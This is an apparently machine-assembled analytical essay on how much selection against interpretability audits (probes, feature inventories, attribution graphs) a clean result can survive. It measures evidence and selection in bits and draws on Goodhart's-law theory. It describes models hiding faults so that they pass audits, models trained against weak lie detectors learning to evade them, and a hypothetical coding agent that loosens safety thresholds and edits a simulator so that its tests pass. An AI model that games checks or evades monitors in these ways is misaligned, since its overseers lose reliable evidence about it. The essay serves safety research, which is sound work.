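# Bits of selection and how much of it an interpretability audit can withstand

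## Audits, selection and what a bit measures

An interpretability audit is an inspection of a trained AI model's internal computations. Developers of large language models use these audits to look for faults that a test of the model's answers could miss, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive users. A model is misaligned if it has the fault the auditors are looking for, and aligned otherwise. An audit is clean if the auditors find no sign of the fault.

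A clean audit is evidence that the model is aligned. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the quality of the audit and partly on what the developer did before getting the clean result. A developer who trains one model and audits it once learns something quite different from a developer who altered or discarded many models until one passed. The second developer has selected on the audit, and selection can produce clean results even when the fault remains. Both the evidence and the selection can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, and in both cases one bit is a factor of two.

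### The retraining loop

A developer trains a model and audits it for a fault. If the audit shows a sign of the fault, the developer changes something, such as the training data, the reward or the simulated environments in which the model practises tasks, then trains and audits again. This loop stops only when the audit is clean, so the released model has a clean audit whether the changes removed the fault or only the sign of it.

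Developers use evaluation results to guide training. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, lists what the next round of safety training should focus on among the decisions that evaluations inform. The danger is described by Goodhart's law: once people optimise for a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the property they care about, it tends to stop tracking that property.

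In its April 2026 risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the problem "Goodharting". A model trained directly on an alignment evaluation might learn to do well on it without behaving the same way in comparable situations. Frequent iteration against evaluations, "using interventions with many degrees of freedom", could have a similar effect. To guard against this, Anthropic separates its sources of evidence, much as machine learning researchers split data into training, validation and test sets. Auditing and monitoring serve as the test set, and staff do not train or iterate against them while developing a fix. When an audit finds a problem, staff build a small fixed evaluation that recreates it and test fixes on that evaluation. The data for the fix comes from a third source, separate from both the audit and the evaluation.

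This arrangement slows the flow of information from the audit to the next model but does not stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that audit findings inform training indirectly. For example, after early internal use of Mythos Preview, it added training environments that penalise privilege escalation and destructive workarounds, developed without iterating against any evaluation. Anthropic judges the risk of Goodharting to be low, but its argument is qualitative and rests on the design of the process rather than an amount of selection.

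The loop can also run without people. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure. It found fixes for all ten that did not degrade the models' capabilities. Those benchmarks measure behaviour rather than internal computation, but the same procedure could use an interpretability signal, and an automated system can repeat the loop far more often than a human team would.

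Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. It gives four supporting claims, one of which is the outcome of the alignment assessment.

### Three kinds of audit signal

The audit signal is what the audit reports about the model. It may be a number, a list or an account of a mechanism.

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to these activations. They collect labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and look for a weighted sum that is high for one kind and low for the other. The probe then gives new text a single numerical score, and the developer decides which scores count as clean.

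A sparse feature inventory lists which learned features are active in the model and how strongly. Researchers obtain the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder for a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features include "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors looked for features that causally affected the output by using gradients, which estimate how much the output would shift if a feature changed slightly. An inventory is clean if no worrying feature is active where it should not be.

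A circuit-level account describes which parts of the network compute a behaviour and how they act on one another. One form is the attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the arrows are estimates of how much each feature contributed to the next, from the input words to the output. An auditor might see from such a graph that a refusal depends on features for a dangerous request, or on features for the presence of an examiner. The account is clean if the mechanism contains no step that belongs to the fault. Both attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features have moved from research into use. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools Anthropic used to investigate the model's behaviour.

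Richer signals are often reduced to a number. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines one example, the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 on measures that include whether the model internally treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect this state to a concrete choice. The published figure is the share of transcripts that score at least 6, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. A developer could select on the readings, the scores or the share, which differ in how detailed they are.

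### Selection bits

The standard way to count selection goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which quantifies how small a target an optimiser hits. The measure ranks all possible outcomes by preference and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal.

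For audits, the outcomes are candidate models, ranked by audit result. The number of bits of selection is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of candidates that would do at least as well as the chosen model. Choosing the best of 8 models is 3 bits of selection, choosing the best of 1,000 is about 10, and each doubling of the pool adds one bit. The same formula applies when a developer retrains until a model passes the audit. If one candidate in eight would pass, a passing model represents 3 bits of selection, regardless of how many attempts it took.

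The fraction depends on a baseline, and the choice of baseline is the weak point of the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this dependence explicit by restating the fraction as the default probability of doing at least as well as one did. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes thus scores 2 bits, because the default chance of doing at least that well is a quarter. One reader commented that working out the correct default distribution is essentially the entire problem. In the retraining loop, the natural default is the range of models the developer would have produced without looking at the audit, which nobody observes directly. Yudkowsky conceded from the start that exact figures would be unobtainable for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to compare against.

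The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Second place out of three gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as first place or barely better than last. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries two repairs that use utilities, numerical values for how good each outcome is. The first is the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It fails because adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability can push the result arbitrarily close to zero. The second, which draws on work by John Wentworth, translates utility into description length. Doubling every utility then doubles the number of bits, although the preferences are the same. The essay ends without a satisfactory replacement. For an audit that a model either passes or fails, ignoring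 the size of the differences loses little, since the ranking has only two levels.

### KL divergence and the best of n

A second measure, KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler), shows how far an optimised distribution *p* has moved from the original distribution *q*. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, define it as the integral of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. This is the average, over outcomes drawn from the optimised distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. KL divergence applies even when there is no pool of candidates to count, as in reinforcement learning.

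In best-of-n selection one draws n candidates from the same source, scores each with a proxy and keeps the highest. Aminian and colleagues study this for a language model's answers to a prompt, but the formula does not depend on what the candidates are. The KL divergence is at most

ln n − (n−1)/n nats,

and it reaches that value under some assumptions, roughly that candidates do not tie.

Each candidate has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original distribution that scores below it. For an ordinary candidate, every rank is equally likely. The winner has a rank below u only if all n candidates do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n.

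For n = 8 the formula gives 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats, or 1.7 bits, against 3 selection bits. For n = 1,000 it gives 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, against 10. The two counts differ because the number of selection bits, log₂ n, is the KL divergence of a rule that draws at random from exactly the top 1/n of the original distribution. The best-of-n winner sometimes falls outside that top slice. This happens 34% of the time with 8 candidates and 37% of the time with 1,000. The formula subtracts (n−1)/n to account for these misses. That term never exceeds 1 nat, so it hardly matters after heavy selection, but at n = 2 it reduces 1 bit to 0.28.

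Ties can reduce the figure much further. Suppose half of all candidates pass an audit that reports only pass or fail. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 is then choosing at random among about 500 models that passed, which moves the distribution by 1 bit instead of 8.5.

KL divergence also limits how much selection can achieve. Aminian and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that the expected true reward can rise by no more than the maximum reward times the square root of half the divergence in nats. For the best of 8, that allows a rise of up to 78% of the maximum. From about the best of 20, the bound exceeds the whole range of the reward and excludes nothing. A small number of retrainings is therefore enough to make this guarantee uninformative, but that does not show that any harm has occurred.

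### Evidence bits and mutual information

Evidence requires a comparison between aligned and misaligned models, and neither count so far includes one. A reader's comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* shows why this matters, using an example in which any real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being matched without an optimiser, but it is still evidence against an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done far better. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

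The evidence bits from a clean audit are the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between an aligned model's chance of passing and a misaligned model's chance. If a detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones (its false-pass rate), the ratio is nine, and a clean result provides log₂ 9, or about 3.2, evidence bits. That result multiplies the odds that the model is aligned by nine, whatever the prior odds. If half the models are misaligned, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and the chance that a clean model is aligned rises from 50% to 90%. If only 1% are misaligned, the odds go from 99:1 to 891:1, and the chance rises from 99% to 99.9%.

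Mutual information depends on how common misalignment is, because it is the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another, over both clean and failed audits. When half the models are misaligned, the detector is right 90% of the time. In those cases, the probability of the true answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. In the other 10%, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.53 bits.

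When 1% of models are misaligned, the mutual information of the same detector is 0.025 bits. Out of 1,000 models, the detector catches 9 of the 10 that are misaligned but also flags 99 aligned ones. A flagged model therefore has only an 8% chance of being misaligned, and a clean result mostly confirms that a model is aligned, which was nearly certain already. There is also less to learn, because the initial uncertainty about each model is only 0.08 bits.

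The mutual information between an audit's result and the answer to a question cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about that answer. For a yes-or-no question, that uncertainty is at most 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. An audit can therefore convey at most 1 bit, on average, about whether a model is misaligned, however long its report. Output bits, the number of bits it takes to write the report down, have no such limit. A score from 1 to 10 takes 3.3 bits, and a feature inventory or a circuit-level account takes many more. The extra bits may still be valuable, because they can describe which fault the model has, where it is in the network and when it appears.

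A clean result can provide 3.2 evidence bits despite the ceiling, because the ceiling limits the average gain over all outcomes and evidence bits measure a ratio for just one. If the false-pass rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, a clean result would provide 9.8 evidence bits, and the mutual information would still be below 1 bit.

A developer who keeps the best-scoring of eight models has applied 3 selection bits. One clean result from the detector above, on a model that nobody had selected, provided 3.2 evidence bits. Selection bits measure how rare a result is among the candidates, while evidence bits measure how well it separates aligned models from misaligned ones. The shared unit does not by itself justify subtracting 3 from 3.2 and concluding that 0.2 bits of evidence remain. How much selection can an audit signal withstand before a clean result stops being evidence?

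## The view that selection uses up an audit's evidence

One view is that an audit can withstand about as many bits of selection as it can supply bits of evidence. On this view, each time developers use an audit result to decide which model to keep, they use up some of that evidence. If they apply more bits of selection than the audit can supply bits of evidence, the model they keep will pass whether or not it is aligned.

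*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of the worry. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on what an interpretability technique reveals about how the model produced it, because such training would teach the model to defeat the technique and developers would lose their means of noticing misbehaviour. He therefore calls the bits of optimization pressure from such a technique "precious". Both writers were warning about training against the audit, which changes the model's weights. The budget argument also applies to resampling, where the developer only discards the models that fail.

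### A pass-or-fail audit

Suppose that an audit reports only pass or fail, and that a misaligned model passes 1 time in 32. Suppose also that every candidate is misaligned, because the fault comes from something the developer never changes, such as a flaw in the reward that all the candidates share. With a false-pass rate f and n candidates, the chance of at least one clean audit is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

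A single misaligned candidate passes the audit 3% of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 22% after 8 candidates and 64% after 32. Finding a misaligned model that passes therefore takes about 5 bits of selection, or a search through about 32 candidates. In general, the number of bits of selection that a pass-or-fail audit can withstand is about minus the base-2 logarithm of its false-pass rate.

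An outsider who learns only that the released model passed has evidence that the developer's candidates are all aligned and would all pass, rather than all misaligned. In bits, this evidence is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the chance given by the formula.

| Candidates | Size of the search (log₂ n) | Chance of a clean audit if all are misaligned | Evidence bits in a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
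| 1 | 0 | 3% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 32 | 5 | 64% | 0.6 |
| 128 | 7 | 98% | 0.03 |

At first, each doubling of the search removes a little under one bit of evidence. Subtracting selection bits from evidence bits is roughly right in this setting. With 5 bits of evidence and 3 bits of selection, it gives 2 bits, and the exact figure is 2.2. The setting is severe because it leaves out any mixture of aligned and misaligned candidates.

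Much of the loss occurs because outsiders don't hear about the failed audits. A record of 31 failures would be strong evidence that the candidates are misaligned, and a pass on the 32nd audit would not reassure anyone who had seen that record. If a developer publishes the number of failures along with the pass, others can correct for the selection themselves.

The formula also assumes that each misaligned candidate has an independent chance of passing the audit, so it may overstate or understate the risk of a false pass. If a probe misses a fault because its training examples contained nothing similar, it will probably miss the fault in every candidate, and if it catches the fault once, it will probably catch it again. In the extreme case, all the candidates pass or fail together, and auditing 32 of them is no more likely to produce a false pass than auditing one. But a developer who uses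 each failure to decide what to change next may reach a false pass in far fewer than 32 attempts.

A developer can increase the budget by adding audits. If two audits each pass 1 misaligned model in 32 and their errors are independent, only 1 in 1,024 passes both, so the budget rises from 5 bits to 10. It is harder to show that the budget is that large. To be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is at most 1 in 32, a developer would have to run the audit on about 95 models known to be misaligned and catch them all. A rate of 1 in 1,024 would take about 3,070 models, and a 20-bit budget would take over 3 million. Nobody could test large budgets directly, so the case for them has to rest on an argument about how the audit works.

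### A graded score

Many audits produce a score, and a developer can keep the best-scoring model instead of waiting for one to pass. A simple analysis treats the score as the truth (how free the model is of the fault) plus an error. Suppose the truth and the error are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and the correlation between score and truth is 0.7.

The best of 1,000 candidates then scores on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and its true value is 0.7 times as far above the mean, or 2.3 standard deviations. The rest is luck, so a developer who trusted the score would overestimate the candidate by nearly one standard deviation. The ratio is the same at every level of selection. The best of 8 scores 1.4 and has a true value of 1.0, and the best of a million scores 4.9 and has a true value of 3.4.

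In the Gaussian case, then, harder selection continues to produce better models, but the score becomes less useful for comparing the models that remain. The correlation between score and truth is 0.7 over all candidates, 0.39 within the top eighth, and 0.25 within the top thousandth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of selection bits. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination "benign" because the truth rises without limit even as the score stops being informative.

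This result is much milder than the one for the pass-or-fail audit. Selection uses up the score's power to discriminate further, but the developer keeps the improvement already gained. The results differ because all the candidates in the first example were misaligned, so the developer had nothing good to select, whereas here some candidates really are much better than others.

### Errors with heavy tails

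The Gaussian result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. An error of ten standard deviations essentially never occurs under a Gaussian, but it is only unusual under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations. In the easiest, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential, the borderline between light and heavy tails. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that once an error exceeds some level, the expected further excess doesn't depend on that level. Past a certain point, stricter selection therefore yields candidates with larger errors but the same distribution of truth. If the error averages 0.01, the expected truth stops rising after 6.6 selection bits, at about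 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. If the error averages 0.5, it stops rising after only 1.2 bits, at 0.66.

With a power-law error, the truth goes down again as selection increases. Suppose the truth is still uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is at least 0.01, with a probability density proportional to the error to the power −3.5. The correlation between score and truth is then 0.9987, which would look excellent in any validation test.

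| Selection bits | Expected truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 6.4 | 0.99 |
| 12.3 | 0.88 |
| 17.8 | 0.64 |
| 25.1 | 0.52 |

The truth peaks after about 6 bits of selection, and by 25 bits nearly all of the gain is gone. Since the truth cannot exceed 1, any candidate that scores far above 1 must have a large error. When the threshold is that high, a high truth hardly improves a candidate's chances of clearing it, so the survivors come to resemble the original population. Experimenters have found similar rises and falls when optimizing against learned reward models.

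El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the truth. When the error has a thick tail, selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than ε can be counterproductive. That limits selection to about 1 bit at a correlation of 0.9 and 2.8 bits at 0.99. For Gaussian errors, the limit is a fraction of about exp(−1/(2ε²)), or about 36 bits at a correlation of 0.99. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to how much selection a score can withstand, since two scores with the same correlation in validation can differ by more than 30 bits.

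Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state general conditions for the two outcomes. They write the proxy as V + X, where V is the truth and X an independent error, and model optimization as keeping only candidates whose proxy exceeds a threshold t. As t grows, the expected truth among the survivors falls back to the average of the original population if three conditions hold:

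- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For two independent errors, the chance that their sum exceeds x must approach twice the chance that a single error does. In other words, when the sum is very large, one of the two is almost always responsible.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some power p greater than 1, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must tend to zero.

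This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, a name that could mislead because the selected models are no worse on average than unselected ones. The outcome is still bad for an audit, because the released model looks outstanding and the developer has learned nothing about it.

Their converse theorem also requires independence. If P(X > t+1) / P(X > t) tends to zero, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the expected truth grows without bound as t rises. Gaussian errors satisfy the condition on the ratio, but exponential errors do not because their ratio is constant. The theorem does not apply as it stands if V has an upper limit. For example, the share of situations in which a model behaves honestly cannot exceed 1.

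Heavy tails also make KL divergence an unsafe way to measure the budget. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. For example, raising the chance of a one-in-a-million event to 1% takes only 0.12 bits of KL divergence. If that event has a score of 10,000, the average score rises by 100. A developer could strictly limit KL divergence and still see the proxy rise sharply while the true value stays the same. This cannot happen with light tails, because a limit on the divergence also limits the average score.

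To test whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers. They recorded the rewards for 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, and also searched directly for inputs with extreme rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case among the random strings. The inputs found by the search were so improbable, and their rewards so modest, that using the best of them 1% of the time would require 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

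That is somewhat reassuring for people who train on reward models, but less so for people who select on audits, because the errors of a probe or a feature inventory would need their own measurements. Even a sample of 30,000 shows the distribution only out to about 15 bits, since the rarest event it is likely to contain has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The existing measurements were also of rewards rather than errors, which are harder to observe because measuring them requires knowing the truth.

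Many audit scores have a ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. But once many candidates score 10 out of 10, the score no longer separates them, and the audit is pass-or-fail again. Its false-pass rate is then the share of misaligned models that get the top score.

### Errors that depend on the truth

All these results except the one on KL divergence assume that the error is independent of the truth. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems not to hold in practice. It is especially doubtful for an audit, because a model that hides its fault causes an error precisely when the model is faulty.

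El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error depends on the truth and, as selection becomes stricter, the expected truth of the selected candidates tends to minus infinity. The truth ranges from zero down to arbitrarily negative values, with worse values exponentially rarer. At every level of truth, the error averages zero and has the same variance, but its tail is slightly thicker where the truth is worse. Auditors who checked the average and spread of the error separately for good and bad models would find nothing wrong, because the difference is confined to the rare, extreme errors that strict selection picks out.

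Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case where the truth is positive, with an average of 1, and large errors come mainly from candidates whose truth is close to zero. Selecting on the score drives the truth down to its minimum. They observe that, counterintuitively, the truth falls faster as the threshold rises if the error has a lighter tail. But a lighter tail also means that fewer candidates clear a given threshold, and the two effects cancel when selection is measured in bits. Once selection is strict, each further bit roughly halves the expected truth regardless of the tail, so ten more bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand.

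Dependence between truth and error does less damage when both are Gaussian. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if the two are jointly Gaussian, and the truth varies more than the error, stricter selection raises the truth without limit, however they are correlated. Without the variance condition, stricter selection can lower the truth. Suppose the truth has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that bad models tend to get errors that raise their scores. Each extra point on the threshold then lowers the expected truth by a quarter of a point. An ordinary validation test would reveal this problem, because the score and the truth are negatively correlated from the start. The heavy-tailed examples are more worrying because validation may not reveal the problem.

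*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from such results that developers cannot tell in advance where optimization will start to do harm, because they cannot characterize the gap between their proxy and their real goal. The paper argues that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on how far developers optimize it. The claim that developers cannot predict where harm starts seems right, and it applies to audits too. A developer who has never measured the truth at 15 bits of selection has no good reason to trust a score there. The claim that harm is the default is weaker, because ignorance about the tails does not make heavy tails likely, and the measurements on reward models suggest that they are not heavy. It is also unclear how anyone would choose a number for the limit if nobody can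 locate the point where harm starts.

### How much information a safe reward needs

The most general argument for a budget assumes no particular distribution of errors. It concerns how much information about the real goal a proxy must contain before a very capable optimizer can safely pursue it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on that amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*.

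In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer has a true reward, which assigns each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write it down exactly, so they give an AI agent a proxy reward. The agent learns how the world works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a serious blackout.

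The bound compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes does little good and little harm. A robot with random controls, for example, falls over. The best value such an agent can achieve is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of the world before anyone deployed the AI. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it will rearrange the world to pursue a meaningless goal. The best value it can achieve is the "primordial value", which is assumed to be near zero. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

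Let t be the threshold, and let b be a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the attainability: for each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, average this over the possible environments, and use the largest result for any outcome. If the agent's expected true reward is at least t, the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy must be at least

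(1/p) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))] bits.

The theorem's two main conditions are that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable.

The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. It measures how far the designer needs to improve on an arbitrary choice, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs others to fall back on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to rank about a million safe outcomes.

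The proof is short in a special case. Suppose each outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0), and a fraction b are safe. Suppose we then deal the outcomes at random into L = 1/p groups, pick one group at random, and make only its members attainable. The agent knows which group was picked and takes the member with the highest proxy reward. But the designer fixed the proxy without knowing the group, so the proxy must already determine a top choice in each of the L groups.

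A blind choice would be safe with probability b. For the top choice in a group to be safe with probability t, it must depend on the true rewards in that group, and the information needed is at least the KL divergence in the brackets. Rewards in different groups are independent, so these amounts add up over all L groups. The top choices could be safer in some groups than in others, but KL divergence is convex, so the total is still at least L times the divergence at the average probability, which is the bound.

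For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bracket equals 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives a bound of about 2.3 million bits. Nearly all of this comes from the attainability. Halving the baseline raises the bound only to 2.8 million bits, while making outcomes ten times harder to attain raises it to 23 million.

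The 2.3 million bits come to only about 290 kilobytes, though Marklund and colleagues regard the requirement as prohibitive in realistic settings. Their estimate for the coding agent is far larger, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. That estimate looks too high, because the bracket counts the bits needed to land somewhere in the safe set, and a full description of an outcome usually takes many more. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to single one out, even if describing it in full would take terabytes. The bound becomes astronomical only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or attainability is extremely low.

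The paper also contains a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, a penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to that start, and some of those policies are sometimes truly better than others. Then for any positive number of bits K, however small, there is a proxy that contains at most K bits about the true reward, and a level of optimization at which the agent does better than the contemporary value.

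To prove this, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding independent Gaussian noise to a small multiple of the true reward. Shrinking the multiple makes the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. When the agent begins to optimize, the true value initially rises at a positive rate, proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. So the first small amount of optimization helps even when the proxy is very poor. The theorem guarantees that a helpful amount exists, but it does not give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the true reward, the same favourable assumption as in the simple model of a graded score.

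### The assumptions behind the bound

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is very strong, because it means that nothing the designer conveys about one outcome helps with any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption. Someone who objects to one blackout objects to nearly all of them, and a short instruction can cover an enormous number of cases.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells, with the reward constant within each cell and independent between cells. The same bound then holds, with the chance that a cell is attainable replacing the chance that a single outcome is. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or unattainable together. The bound depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose each cell has 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.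 If the outcomes in a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, the bound remains 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, a cell is attainable about one time in a thousand, and the bound drops to roughly 2,300 bits. With a million independent outcomes per cell, it is under 4 bits. Using the theorem to determine how much information a safe reward needs therefore requires knowing how both preferences and opportunities cluster.

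The agent in the theorem is also a near-perfect optimizer, which knows the environment and finds the best of all possible policies. A developer who retrains a model 30 times and keeps the one with the cleanest audit applies only about 5 bits of selection, far less than that agent does. Goldilocks' Law fits this situation better, and it suggests that a modest amount of selection on a weak signal can do good. The bound becomes more relevant if automated systems run the loop many thousands of times, or if developers train against the audit directly. Even then, a developer can revise the proxy between rounds, whereas the designer in the theorem has to fix it in advance. Marklund and colleagues propose continual updating as a way around their result.

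The last difficulty is that the theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, whereas an interpretability audit examines the computation that leads to them. Two models that produce the same outcome can have quite different internal readings. Including the readings in the description of the outcome would make it hard to maintain that the values of different outcomes are independent, since auditors use the readings because they expect them to vary with how the model will behave elsewhere.

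The bound also does not measure the information that an audit has to supply. The 2.3 million bits in the example describe everything the designer wants, and the proxy must contain them all because the agent will use it to choose among all possible outcomes. An audit for a hidden goal only has to distinguish models that have the goal from models that do not. How much selection such an audit can withstand still depends on its false-pass rate, the tail of its errors, and whether those errors are largest for the models that are most important to catch.

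## The view that the way of selecting matters more than the amount

The budget argument is about how much a developer selects. In a March 2025 post titled *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that how the developer selects matters more. He was answering the claim that a developer whose detector finds misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector. He added a third option, resampling, in which the developer discards the failed model and trains another with a different idea.

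### Resampling and training in one scenario

Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, most of them bad, and a model trained with a randomly picked idea is aligned 10% of the time. The developer also has an audit that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The audit is easy to circumvent, because a very small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Aligned models that fail could likewise be made to pass and stay aligned.

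Out of 1,000 models trained from this list, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A developer who resamples until a model passes ends up with one of these 180 models at random, so the chance that it is aligned is 50%. The number of tries doesn't change this, because every new model has the same 9% chance of being aligned and passing and the same 9% chance of being misaligned and passing.

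Now suppose the developer trains against the audit by including a penalty for failure in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, can remove the penalty by making the small change that turns a failing model into a passing one. If it does this every time, all 1,000 models pass. Only 100 of them are aligned, so a passing model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without an audit.

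MacDermott compares this to two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker and test candidates by asking them to translate one sentence. One stops strangers in the street and asks on the spot, and whoever succeeds probably does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so a passer-by who speaks no French looks up the translation and collects the money.

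### How firm the 10% is

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about gradient descent, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post about using such signals in training, repeats both figures without this caveat.

According to a reply to MacDermott's post, closeness in the weights does not by itself determine the outcome, because the penalty is only one term in a loss that already favours some models over others. Suppose the rest of the loss gives misaligned models that fail the audit a 10-unit advantage over those that pass. A penalty worth 1 unit then changes very little. The same penalty has a large effect if the rest of the loss is nearly equal for the two groups, but the result still depends on whether training can also easily reach an aligned model.

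*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that partly supports MacDermott's expectation. The experimenters took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%. But when the experimenters added a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions. The corrected model passed the usual test but kept part of the fault. The support is only partial because the further training also reduced the fault, with misaligned answers uncommon even under the coding prompt, and because it used examples of good answers instead of a penalty from an audit.

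Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises work by the research organisation FAR, in which models trained against a weak lie detector learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a stronger detector, or with training that kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. MacDermott's 10% is therefore a reasonable guess for the audit in his scenario, which he assumes is easy to circumvent, but not for audits in general.

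### The scenario in bits

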